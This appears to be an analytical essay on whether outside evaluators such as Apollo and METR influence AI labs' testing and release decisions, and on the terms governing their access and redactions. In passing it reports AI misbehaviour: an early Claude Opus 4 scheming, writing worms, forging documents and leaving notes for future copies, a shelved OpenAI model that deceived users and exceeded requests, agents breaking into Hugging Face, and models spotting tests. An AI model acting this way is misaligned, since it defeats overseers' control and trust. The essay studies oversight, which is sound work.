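In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test whether an early version of Claude Opus 4 could commit sabotage and whether it was inclined to.

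Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the model tried to write self-spreading worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the model schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, "either internally or externally".

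Anthropic published this advice in the system card it issued with the finished model in May 2025. This was unusually open, since Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing system cards (Fortune, 2025), but the public still learned of the warning only once the model was out.

Anthropic called the increase in such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning" and attributed most of it to a fault it had not yet fixed in the version Apollo tested. That version followed harmful instructions far too readily when they appeared in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and it never used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant.

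Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen, so it would probably have fixed this fault without them. We also don't know how well the fix worked on Apollo's tests, because Anthropic had no results from them for the final model. Based on similar scenarios of its own, Anthropic judged that the final model now behaved roughly like other released models.

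A contributor to the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called the decision not to hire Apollo again for the final version "a strange choice", but thought companies that neither admit such risks nor take precautions were far worse. Both points seem right. Apollo already had the tests, and rerunning them was the obvious way to find out whether its objection still applied.

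Apollo had also advised Anthropic against using the early version internally. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the tests whether its staff stopped using that version.

### METR's recommendations on gpt-oss

Reviewers had a better chance to influence OpenAI's gpt-oss, because OpenAI consulted them before it had finished testing. The tests also mattered more than usual because, as OpenAI explained in the model card, it can't add safeguards or revoke access once people have downloaded an open model.

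OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper on retraining models to be dangerous, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model. It wanted only suggestions about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days and that would draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add useful tests. METR (2025) did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, so this review could hardly have stopped the release.

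METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, and the ninth is presumably an urgent one that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions on elicitation, but only two of the six requests for additional tests.

The clearest improvement concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA among four biology tests, so a new model's score on it could help decide whether OpenAI classed that model as "High" capability, the level its safety framework treats as seriously dangerous. METR asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added procedures with deliberate errors to the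 training data so that the retrained copy of the model would get better at finding them.

This is decent evidence that outsiders improved the testing, but much weaker evidence that they affected the release decision. METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them with METR or explain the reasoning behind them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell how close gpt-oss came to a different classification, or whether any of METR's suggestions moved it closer.

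### How METR's criticism changed a risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case of influence. Anthropic argued in the report that the model was very unlikely to take actions of its own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR a draft on 11 February 2026, METR sent back its criticisms on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March. METR published its review on 12 March.

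According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), revisions to the report led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, when dangerous goals could also arise at other stages. The other was that Anthropic hadn't stated clearly enough, ideally as testable claims, what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

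METR (2026) published separate reviews of both drafts of Anthropic's report and recommended that readers use the first review, which gives METR's opinion of the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which criticisms Anthropic answered. Six significant criticisms remained after the revision. The most important was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals.

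Something similar had happened in October 2025, during METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The number of significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, although some of the issues left at the end were new. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted material about how much more computation had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The final report said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate, but didn't include it.

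A lab can also undo such improvements in its next report. The 2025 report's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. Anthropic left this condition out of the 2026 report. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but the revised version still didn't include it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses a later Anthropic report, thezvi (2026) described being sceptical of these reports at first, then changing position because Anthropic was revealing new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. Readers benefit if outside reviewers make such reports more accurate, but METR's objections to the wording of an argument don't make the model any safer. METR also recommended changes in practice, such as keeping some tests in reserve so that nobody could train a model to pass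 them. Its review came too early to record whether Anthropic followed that advice.

The review also came too late to affect the release, since the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR finished. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use without major incidents. An evaluator reviewing the model before release wouldn't have had that evidence.

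### The argument METR found inadequate

METR's next review, published in May 2026, raises the same problem more sharply. It covered Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. That case relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, however, three had said this was likely and two had said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted those five, and four changed their answers. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a no. The survey form was also too crude for its purpose, because its lowest option, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%.

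METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It removed one significant and one minor issue from its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because it expected Anthropic to make corrections, including to the miscounted answer. Even with those corrections, METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate.

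METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it doing so in any dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information. If the answers had been unconvincing, it would have rated some of the issues "critical", its label for a flaw serious enough to make it reject the conclusion.

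If METR had received the same argument before the release, it might well have told Anthropic that the case for low risk had failed. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would then have delayed the release. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### The threshold Anthropic may have crossed

The last of these reviews concerned Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the models the company had on 15 July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

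These two judgments are compatible because a lab sets an early-warning threshold so that a model will cross it before the danger becomes high. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for crossing the threshold. AI abilities must be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's work on the research must be a plausible cause of the speedup.

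Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version would reasonably have thought that Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was.

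Anthropic's public position changed in the week that METR's review appeared, when the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR may have influenced the filing, since Anthropic had the right to redact the review and so must have seen it before publication. But the private August report had already treated crossing the threshold as plausible, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things anyway. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in this project, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

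It is also hard to say how much METR's May review influenced the August report. METR objected in May that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, and by August Anthropic was reporting on the size of the speed-up. This could be a response to METR, but Anthropic had been monitoring its progress for signs of acceleration since at least February, according to METR's review.

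In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR can't take much credit for the increase. It had criticised the evidence for the earlier rating in March, but had agreed with the rating itself, and it didn't publish its review of that part of the August report until October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) records some minor changes that METR made to the review at Anthropic's suggestion.

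### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI has shown that a lab will sometimes give up a major release because of a model's behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, traced the decision to internal testing.

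Apollo had reported rather similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic went on to release. Two cases can't establish that labs obey their own testers and merely listen to outsiders, and these two differ in important ways. Apollo tested an early version, and Anthropic then had time to change the model. OpenAI made its decision two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, while a senator was investigating the company, so it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. METR and Redwood had also helped to investigate that break-in, and their findings may have made OpenAI take deception more seriously, though there's no direct evidence of this.

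The cancellation shows why an outsider might do the most good by improving a lab's own tests. A lab's testers can examine a model throughout its development, and managers expect their results before deciding on a release. METR couldn't have cancelled gpt-oss, but it helped OpenAI correct a test that the company might use to judge its next model.

Outsiders who test a model before release often have little evidence on which to object. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged, partly from background trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores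 on 212 benchmarks. Such evidence might reveal an obvious danger, but an evaluator would find it hard to insist on a delay when most of the information came from the lab.

Evaluators have also rarely asked a lab to hold back a model. Of the findings described here, only Apollo's came with advice not to deploy. In its reviews, METR criticised arguments but agreed that the risk was low, and OpenAI didn't ask METR for its opinion on releasing gpt-oss. Outsiders haven't stopped any release, but this is only weak evidence that labs would refuse such a request. It is better evidence that the present arrangements seldom lead to one. By contrast, US export controls led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5.

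### Why the record is hard to read

Much of what evaluators tell labs never becomes public. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR later said that the public evaluation left out some of the context around that report, but that the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions. METR (2026) also wrote a private report for each of the four companies it assessed. If one of these reports led a company to fix something or delay a release by a week, outsiders might never find out.

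Security work has the same problem. Labs have strong reason to fix the weaknesses METR found in its two exercises against their monitoring systems, and good reason not to publish the details. These exercises may well have improved safety more than any of the reviews, but a public list of weaknesses doesn't show which ones the labs fixed.

An evaluator can have an effect without finding anything. A lab that expects Apollo to test for deception may work harder to remove it beforehand. If it succeeds, Apollo will find no deception, and the test will seem to have made no difference. Supporters of outside testing could easily abuse this argument, because it lets them count every clean result as a success. To make it convincing, they would need some sign that the lab changed its behavior because it expected the test, such as internal messages or a change in its schedule.

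It's also hard to assign credit when a lab and an outside evaluator find the same fault. Anthropic may be right that it had noticed Opus 4's problems by itself, but any lab would prefer to say so. Evaluators have an incentive to claim the credit themselves, since donors like to hear that their money changed something.

Finally, a lab can choose whom it invites, which model they see and what they may comment on. A lab that expects a damaging result can invite nobody, or ask only about its methods. The public cases therefore come disproportionately from labs that were willing to listen, and probably make labs in general look more responsive to criticism than they are. They can also make a relatively open lab look worse than a secretive one, because a lab that has never asked for a review has no record of unanswered objections. Anthropic appears in most of these cases partly because it commissioned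 reviews of its risk reports and let METR publish them.

### What would show influence

The simplest improvement would be for a lab to list the faults it already knows about, its risk rating and its planned release date before it reads the evaluator's findings, and to leave a sealed copy with someone outside the company. After the evaluator reports, the lab would record what it changed and why. If Anthropic had done this before hearing from Apollo, readers could check how many of Apollo's findings were new to the company. The sealed copy could stay confidential for a few months if it contained trade secrets.

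To confirm that a lab has fixed a fault, the evaluator needs to rerun its tests on the final model and add some new ones, in case the lab has trained the model to pass the old ones. If Apollo had done this with Opus 4 and withdrawn its advice against release, there would be good evidence that Anthropic had dealt with the objection. If Apollo had repeated the advice, Anthropic would clearly have been overruling an outside evaluator by releasing the model.

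OpenAI's public list of the gpt-oss recommendations it adopted and rejected is a useful model for smaller changes. Such lists would be more informative if the evaluator marked in advance which recommendations it considered most important. Otherwise a lab could adopt many easy suggestions and refuse the one that might delay a release.

Delays are the hardest effect to detect, because labs don't usually announce release dates far ahead and may have several reasons for missing them. A lab could agree beforehand to delay a release by a set period, such as 30 days, if an evaluator made a particular finding. If the evaluator then made that finding and the lab waited, the cause of the delay would be clear. If the lab released the model anyway, the public would learn how much weight it gave the evaluator's advice, provided the evaluator was free to publish that advice.

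## Who decides what evaluators see and publish

Evaluators can criticise a lab in public only if their agreement with the lab allows it, and in 2023 METR's agreements did not. Labs have since shown METR far more and have also let it write about more of what it sees, though less steadily. Under the terms METR and Anthropic set out in October 2026, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove the evidence for them, which it did on a large scale three weeks later.

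### How the terms changed

| Work | What the lab could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Keep METR's findings confidential | Tell nobody outside the labs without permission |
| Four-company assessment, February to March 2026 | Choose which non-public evidence appeared; leave without the public knowing | Write its own conclusions; tell readers if missing evidence mattered |
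| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve the text; block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | Publish whatever depended only on public information |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, published 20 October 2026 | Veto the review | Publish if Anthropic did not use its veto |
| Terms of 14 and 15 October 2026 | Remove any non-public information | Publish its conclusions; disclose that the lab removed something, and whether a finding depended on it |

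If METR had found something alarming under the 2023 terms, which it later described in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the public would not have learned that the finding existed.

By October 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it was seeing internal documents, getting written answers to its questions and interviewing key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this private material, so that readers would at least know which ones they had to take on trust.

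In the four-company assessment, METR let the companies approve which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but gave them no editorial control. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR described this as a notice, not a request for approval, though it made minor corrections and additions in response to comments. METR decided for itself whether a removed passage was relevant enough to its conclusions to tell readers about, and called this a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

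OpenAI's later terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were worse. They required its communications and legal staff to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these staff would check only for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions, and METR reported that they kept to this. But a communications department exists to protect a company's image, so it is an odd choice for checking confidentiality. And because the understanding was informal, OpenAI's lawyers could have ignored it and relied on the contract if METR had found that the model was too dangerous to release.

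Anthropic had a veto over the review that METR published on 20 October, but redacted nothing. Writers who know that a company can veto their report may still write it differently, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here. Anthropic had announced looser terms five days before the review appeared, but the older terms presumably still applied because METR had begun the work under them.

### Employee-like access

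Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised the looser terms in an essay of 12 September. He wanted every leading lab to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

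Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) confirmed that a METR team had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that there were six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave them desks and company equipment but kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

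Anthropic argued for keeping some information private, either because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators would see this material and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else.

METR had set out its own approach to transparency the day before. Importantly, METR has the right to tell readers that a lab removed something and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. It did not have this right in 2023.

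Neither document settles what METR gets to see. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should access or how they should report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges is right about the authority, and this undermines the comparison with banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Because Anthropic promised that access so publicly, it would have to explain the decision to journalists, customers and investors. That gives METR some protection in ordinary disagreements, but much less if it finds something so bad that Anthropic would rather accept the embarrassment of ending the arrangement.

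### What suppressed reports do to the odds

The earlier invented example can also illustrate the downside of a veto. The test flagged 50 of the 100 dangerous models and 45 of the 900 safe ones, so a model that passed still had about a 5.5% chance of being dangerous.

Suppose the lab suppresses 80% of the adverse reports. It suppresses 76 of the 95 and lets 19 appear, 10 of them about dangerous models. The public hears nothing bad about the other 981 models, and 90 of those are dangerous:

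$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{no bad news}) = \frac{0.10 \times (1 - 0.50 \times 0.20)}{0.10 \times (1 - 0.50 \times 0.20) + 0.90 \times (1 - 0.05 \times 0.20)} = \frac{0.090}{0.981} \approx 9.2\%$$

So the absence of bad news lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 9.2%. The public learns almost nothing, even though the test works as well as before and the lab still sees the full results. Worse, a reader who doesn't know about the suppression will assume that silence means a pass and put the chance at 5.5%.

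Now suppose the evaluator can't publish a suppressed report but can announce that the lab suppressed it. The public sees 76 such announcements, and 40 of them (about 53%) concern dangerous models, the same share as for published flags. The absence of an announcement again means that the model passed. The right to announce a suppression is therefore enough to restore the odds, although readers still don't learn what the danger is.

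This doesn't work if labs also hold back good reports. If a lab routinely blocked four-fifths of all reports, 80 of the 800 resulting announcements would be about dangerous models, so an announcement would leave the chance of danger at 10%. METR's right to disclose whether a finding *depended* on removed material helps, because it lets readers tell a harmless deletion from an important one.

Nobody can look up how often labs suppress results, because a secret veto leaves no public trace. Silence may also mean that no test took place. METR warns its staff against confirming even that they *don't* have access to something, because this reveals information by exclusion. The rule makes sense for keeping secrets, but it means that a lab can leave METR out without METR's staff mentioning it.

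### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its first major report under the October terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. Its staff tried to find out how far recursive self-improvement had gone at Anthropic. In this process, AI helps to build better AI, so each generation of models could help to produce the next one sooner, until people can no longer keep up.

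The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would perform. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. It studied records and interviewed people, which suited the question but left it dependent on Anthropic's own measurements.

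The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}} \approx 1.9$$

At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two.

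The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1 (Anthropic has hardly sped up) to 2.9 (it has nearly tripled its pace), and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

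Bot Mutiny reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A relatively slow period before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

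Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to believe. METR placed them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees could first use each one, which an outsider without inside access couldn't have done.

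Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though some members disagreed. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's caution that messier work might not have sped up as much.

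### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The people interviewed gave differing accounts. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

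METR sensibly treated the polls as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still need a week of computing time to run it, and the experiment may then fail. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so the 80% is best read as an informed guess by people who saw more than anyone else outside the company.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

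Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR said at the top of its assessment that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

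Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that could slow the research. METR reported that it saw none. Whether the acceleration continues depends heavily on whether METR is right, and readers can't check its analysis.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together. This makes the redactions more serious, because when informed people interpret the same evidence differently, outsiders need to see it to judge who is right. A summary would have been nearly as useful if the evidence had clearly pointed to one conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

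In November 2026 the public had METR's word as well as Anthropic's, which was an improvement because METR, unlike Anthropic, had no shares to sell that month. But METR's word isn't evidence that readers can examine.

The access did expose a gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Only the public version ruled out a twofold speed-up. METR could draw on both for its companion review and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", Chan and Huamani reported.

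Anthropic has a partial defence. According to Brinsa, the company thought its private central estimate of just under two was more likely to be too high than too low. The public sentence was therefore accurate, though incomplete. Anthropic also let METR publish the comparison, although it could have removed the private wording as non-public information, as a company intent on hiding the difference would have done.

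Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers go faster. That is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrets, because someone who fears a race between labs shouldn't want one lab to publish details that would speed up the others. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check.

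A company that only wanted to protect its lead would write the same thing. Both motives could be present, and an outsider can't tell them apart without reading the deleted passages.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

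Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

That charge seems a little unfair, since withholding information that would speed up rivals' research can serve safety too. But Byrne's request is hard to refuse on those grounds, because Members of Parliament don't train AI models, and showing them the report in confidence would not speed up anyone's research unless it leaked. Anthropic could reasonably ask for a secure reading room and a short list of readers, but it would need another reason to refuse altogether.

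Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report. He also thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic. These views are consistent because an evaluator that depends on the company's permission has to take the best terms it can get, while a legislature can compel disclosure and doesn't need the company's goodwill afterwards.

### Evidence before verification

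Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, described a standard that the assessment would fail to meet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* discusses the growing enthusiasm for having outsiders "verify" that labs are slowing down or "audit" their safety policies. Cotra thinks this work is worth doing eventually, but she worries that people are pursuing it before work that should come first.

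An evaluator can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be true or false. Cotra thinks that most of what labs write about the danger of losing control of AI is too vague to verify, and that no lab's public claims cover all the important questions. The measurements are immature too. For example, labs report how models score on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

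She therefore wants evaluators to behave less like inspectors and more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge difficult scientific questions for themselves by studying the evidence. Cotra hopes this will eventually produce technical standards that apply to every lab, including those in other countries.

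Anthropic's August report illustrates her worry. A verifier asked to check whether AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of two could have seen that the central estimate was just below two and confirmed the public statement. METR asked a broader question and learned something more useful.

One of the three benefits Cotra expects from openness is that labs would learn from one another. Rival labs find it very hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private, so their researchers study each other's published papers and system cards. These rarely contain enough detail for one lab to test another's method of monitoring agents.

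Scientists outside the labs could also help set standards, but they currently know too little to contribute much. Their incentives differ from those of lab employees because a catastrophe would harm them just as badly, while they gain much less from faster progress. Cotra expects standards written with their help to balance safety and speed differently.

The last benefit is that readers could judge the evaluators, which they can't do when an evaluator spends weeks inside a company and publishes only a verdict. If evaluators had to publish their evidence and methods, weak investigations would be easier to recognise, and labs would gain less by choosing friendly investigators. This seems to me the most valuable of the three benefits because it directly addresses the fear of safety-washing. A lab accused of hiring a lenient evaluator could best defend itself with a report that hostile experts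 had read in full.

The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for secrecy, since Cotra wants labs to learn from each other's details and Anthropic fears that they will. The two can sometimes be reconciled. For example, a description of how a lab monitors its agents helps a rival to be safer, and probably doesn't help it much in training a stronger model. But when the danger is the speed of research itself, the evidence of danger and the trade secret are largely the same information. Data showing exactly which part of training has been sped up by AI would also show a competitor where to invest.

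METR came much closer to Cotra's standard with its report on the Hugging Face attack, which she helped write. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could, which nobody could say of the November assessment.

The best objection to Cotra is that some promises need checking now. If labs agree to slow down next spring, somebody has to check whether they do, and a mature science of AI risk won't exist by then. But METR's assessment suggests that verifying a slowdown also requires better evidence first, which supports Cotra, unless the promise concerns something easier to count, such as chips. After eleven weeks with excellent access, METR thought the true acceleration could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, an evaluator might not be sure whether a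 lab had kept a promise to cut its rate of progress by a third.

Repeating a measurement is another way to check it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's November work. Anthropic could partly fix this by letting a second evaluator analyse the same private data without seeing METR's answer. If the two reached similar figures, readers would have a reason to believe them, and Anthropic would not have to publish any trade secrets.

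### Misuse and the evaluator's own security

Some evidence should stay private for a time for reasons unrelated to trade secrets. When METR's staff find a way past the system a lab uses to monitor its agents, publishing the details at once could help an attacker, or an agent that reads them. Software researchers usually give the company time to fix a flaw before they describe it. The same custom would work for many findings about AI, but less well for flaws that nobody can fix, such as a way to get help with a biological weapon from a model that people have already downloaded.

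The labs also have to consider whether an evaluator can protect confidential information. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers methodically probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake.

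METR investigated both incidents with outside security consultants, called them near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. The March theft seems to have cost METR mainly money, since anyone can pay to use those models. The May attempt is more worrying because, three months later, METR's staff began work at Anthropic, where they would see training data and forecasts that a rival company or a foreign government would want.

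METR's precautions go well beyond codenames and are extensive for a small nonprofit. Each evaluation has its own private copy of the testing code. METR allows only approved programs on its computers, commissions or runs security tests at least once a year, and trains new employees with mock interviews in which someone tries to get secrets out of them. These measures might not stop a determined intelligence service, but the labs can't promise to stop one either.

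Working on Anthropic's equipment reduces the danger, because the most sensitive files can stay on the company's machines. But a company can usually monitor the computers it owns, so Anthropic might be able to see which files the evaluators open and perhaps what they write in early drafts. Evaluators need a channel the lab can't read where they can discuss their suspicions.

Secrecy also limits what evaluators can contribute to public debate. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff who comment on a lab must rely only on public information. They may point out that a lab's safety policy lacks a particular component. Outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to managing a certain task, because listeners could infer something from them. The people who know most about the labs are therefore more restricted than most in what they can say about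 them. When Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, she relied on the published report, like any other reader.

Redactions could at least expire. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in the summer of 2026 will be worth much less to competitors once the field has adopted newer methods. Anthropic could agree to release the deleted passages after a year, except any that would help someone build a weapon or break into its systems. If AI research really is moving twice as fast as before, a year is too long to wait for a warning. But the release would let readers check whether METR's judgment had been sound, and decide how far to trust it the next time a lab removes most of the evidence.

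## Money, jobs and the hope of being invited back

A reader who can't see an evaluator's evidence has to decide whether to trust the evaluator, and that depends partly on what the evaluator would lose by upsetting the lab. It might lose a fee, free use of the lab's models, a donor, a friendship, a job offer or an invitation to return next year.

In October 2026 Anthropic said that an independent evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard, but Accenture, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, does not.

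### Fees and free models

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, other research and engineering. Labs measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are short pieces of text, so free tokens are free use of the product.

Gyges considers this a form of payment, because labs sell tokens and Gyges thinks the ones METR gets free are worth millions of dollars. Gyges is right about the tokens METR uses for everyday programming. Those are a subsidy, because the money METR saves on Claude can go to salaries. But a carmaker that lends a car to a crash-test centre isn't bribing the centre, and tokens for testing aren't a payment either, since METR can't test a model without running it.

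The subsidy probably doesn't give the labs much influence over METR, since METR could afford to do without it. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. Even if each employee cost $1 million a year, the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR reported in August 2026 would cover two years of staff costs. METR could remove most of the doubt by publishing the retail value of the tokens it gets from each lab and paying for those it uses on ordinary work.

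### Donors who own part of a lab

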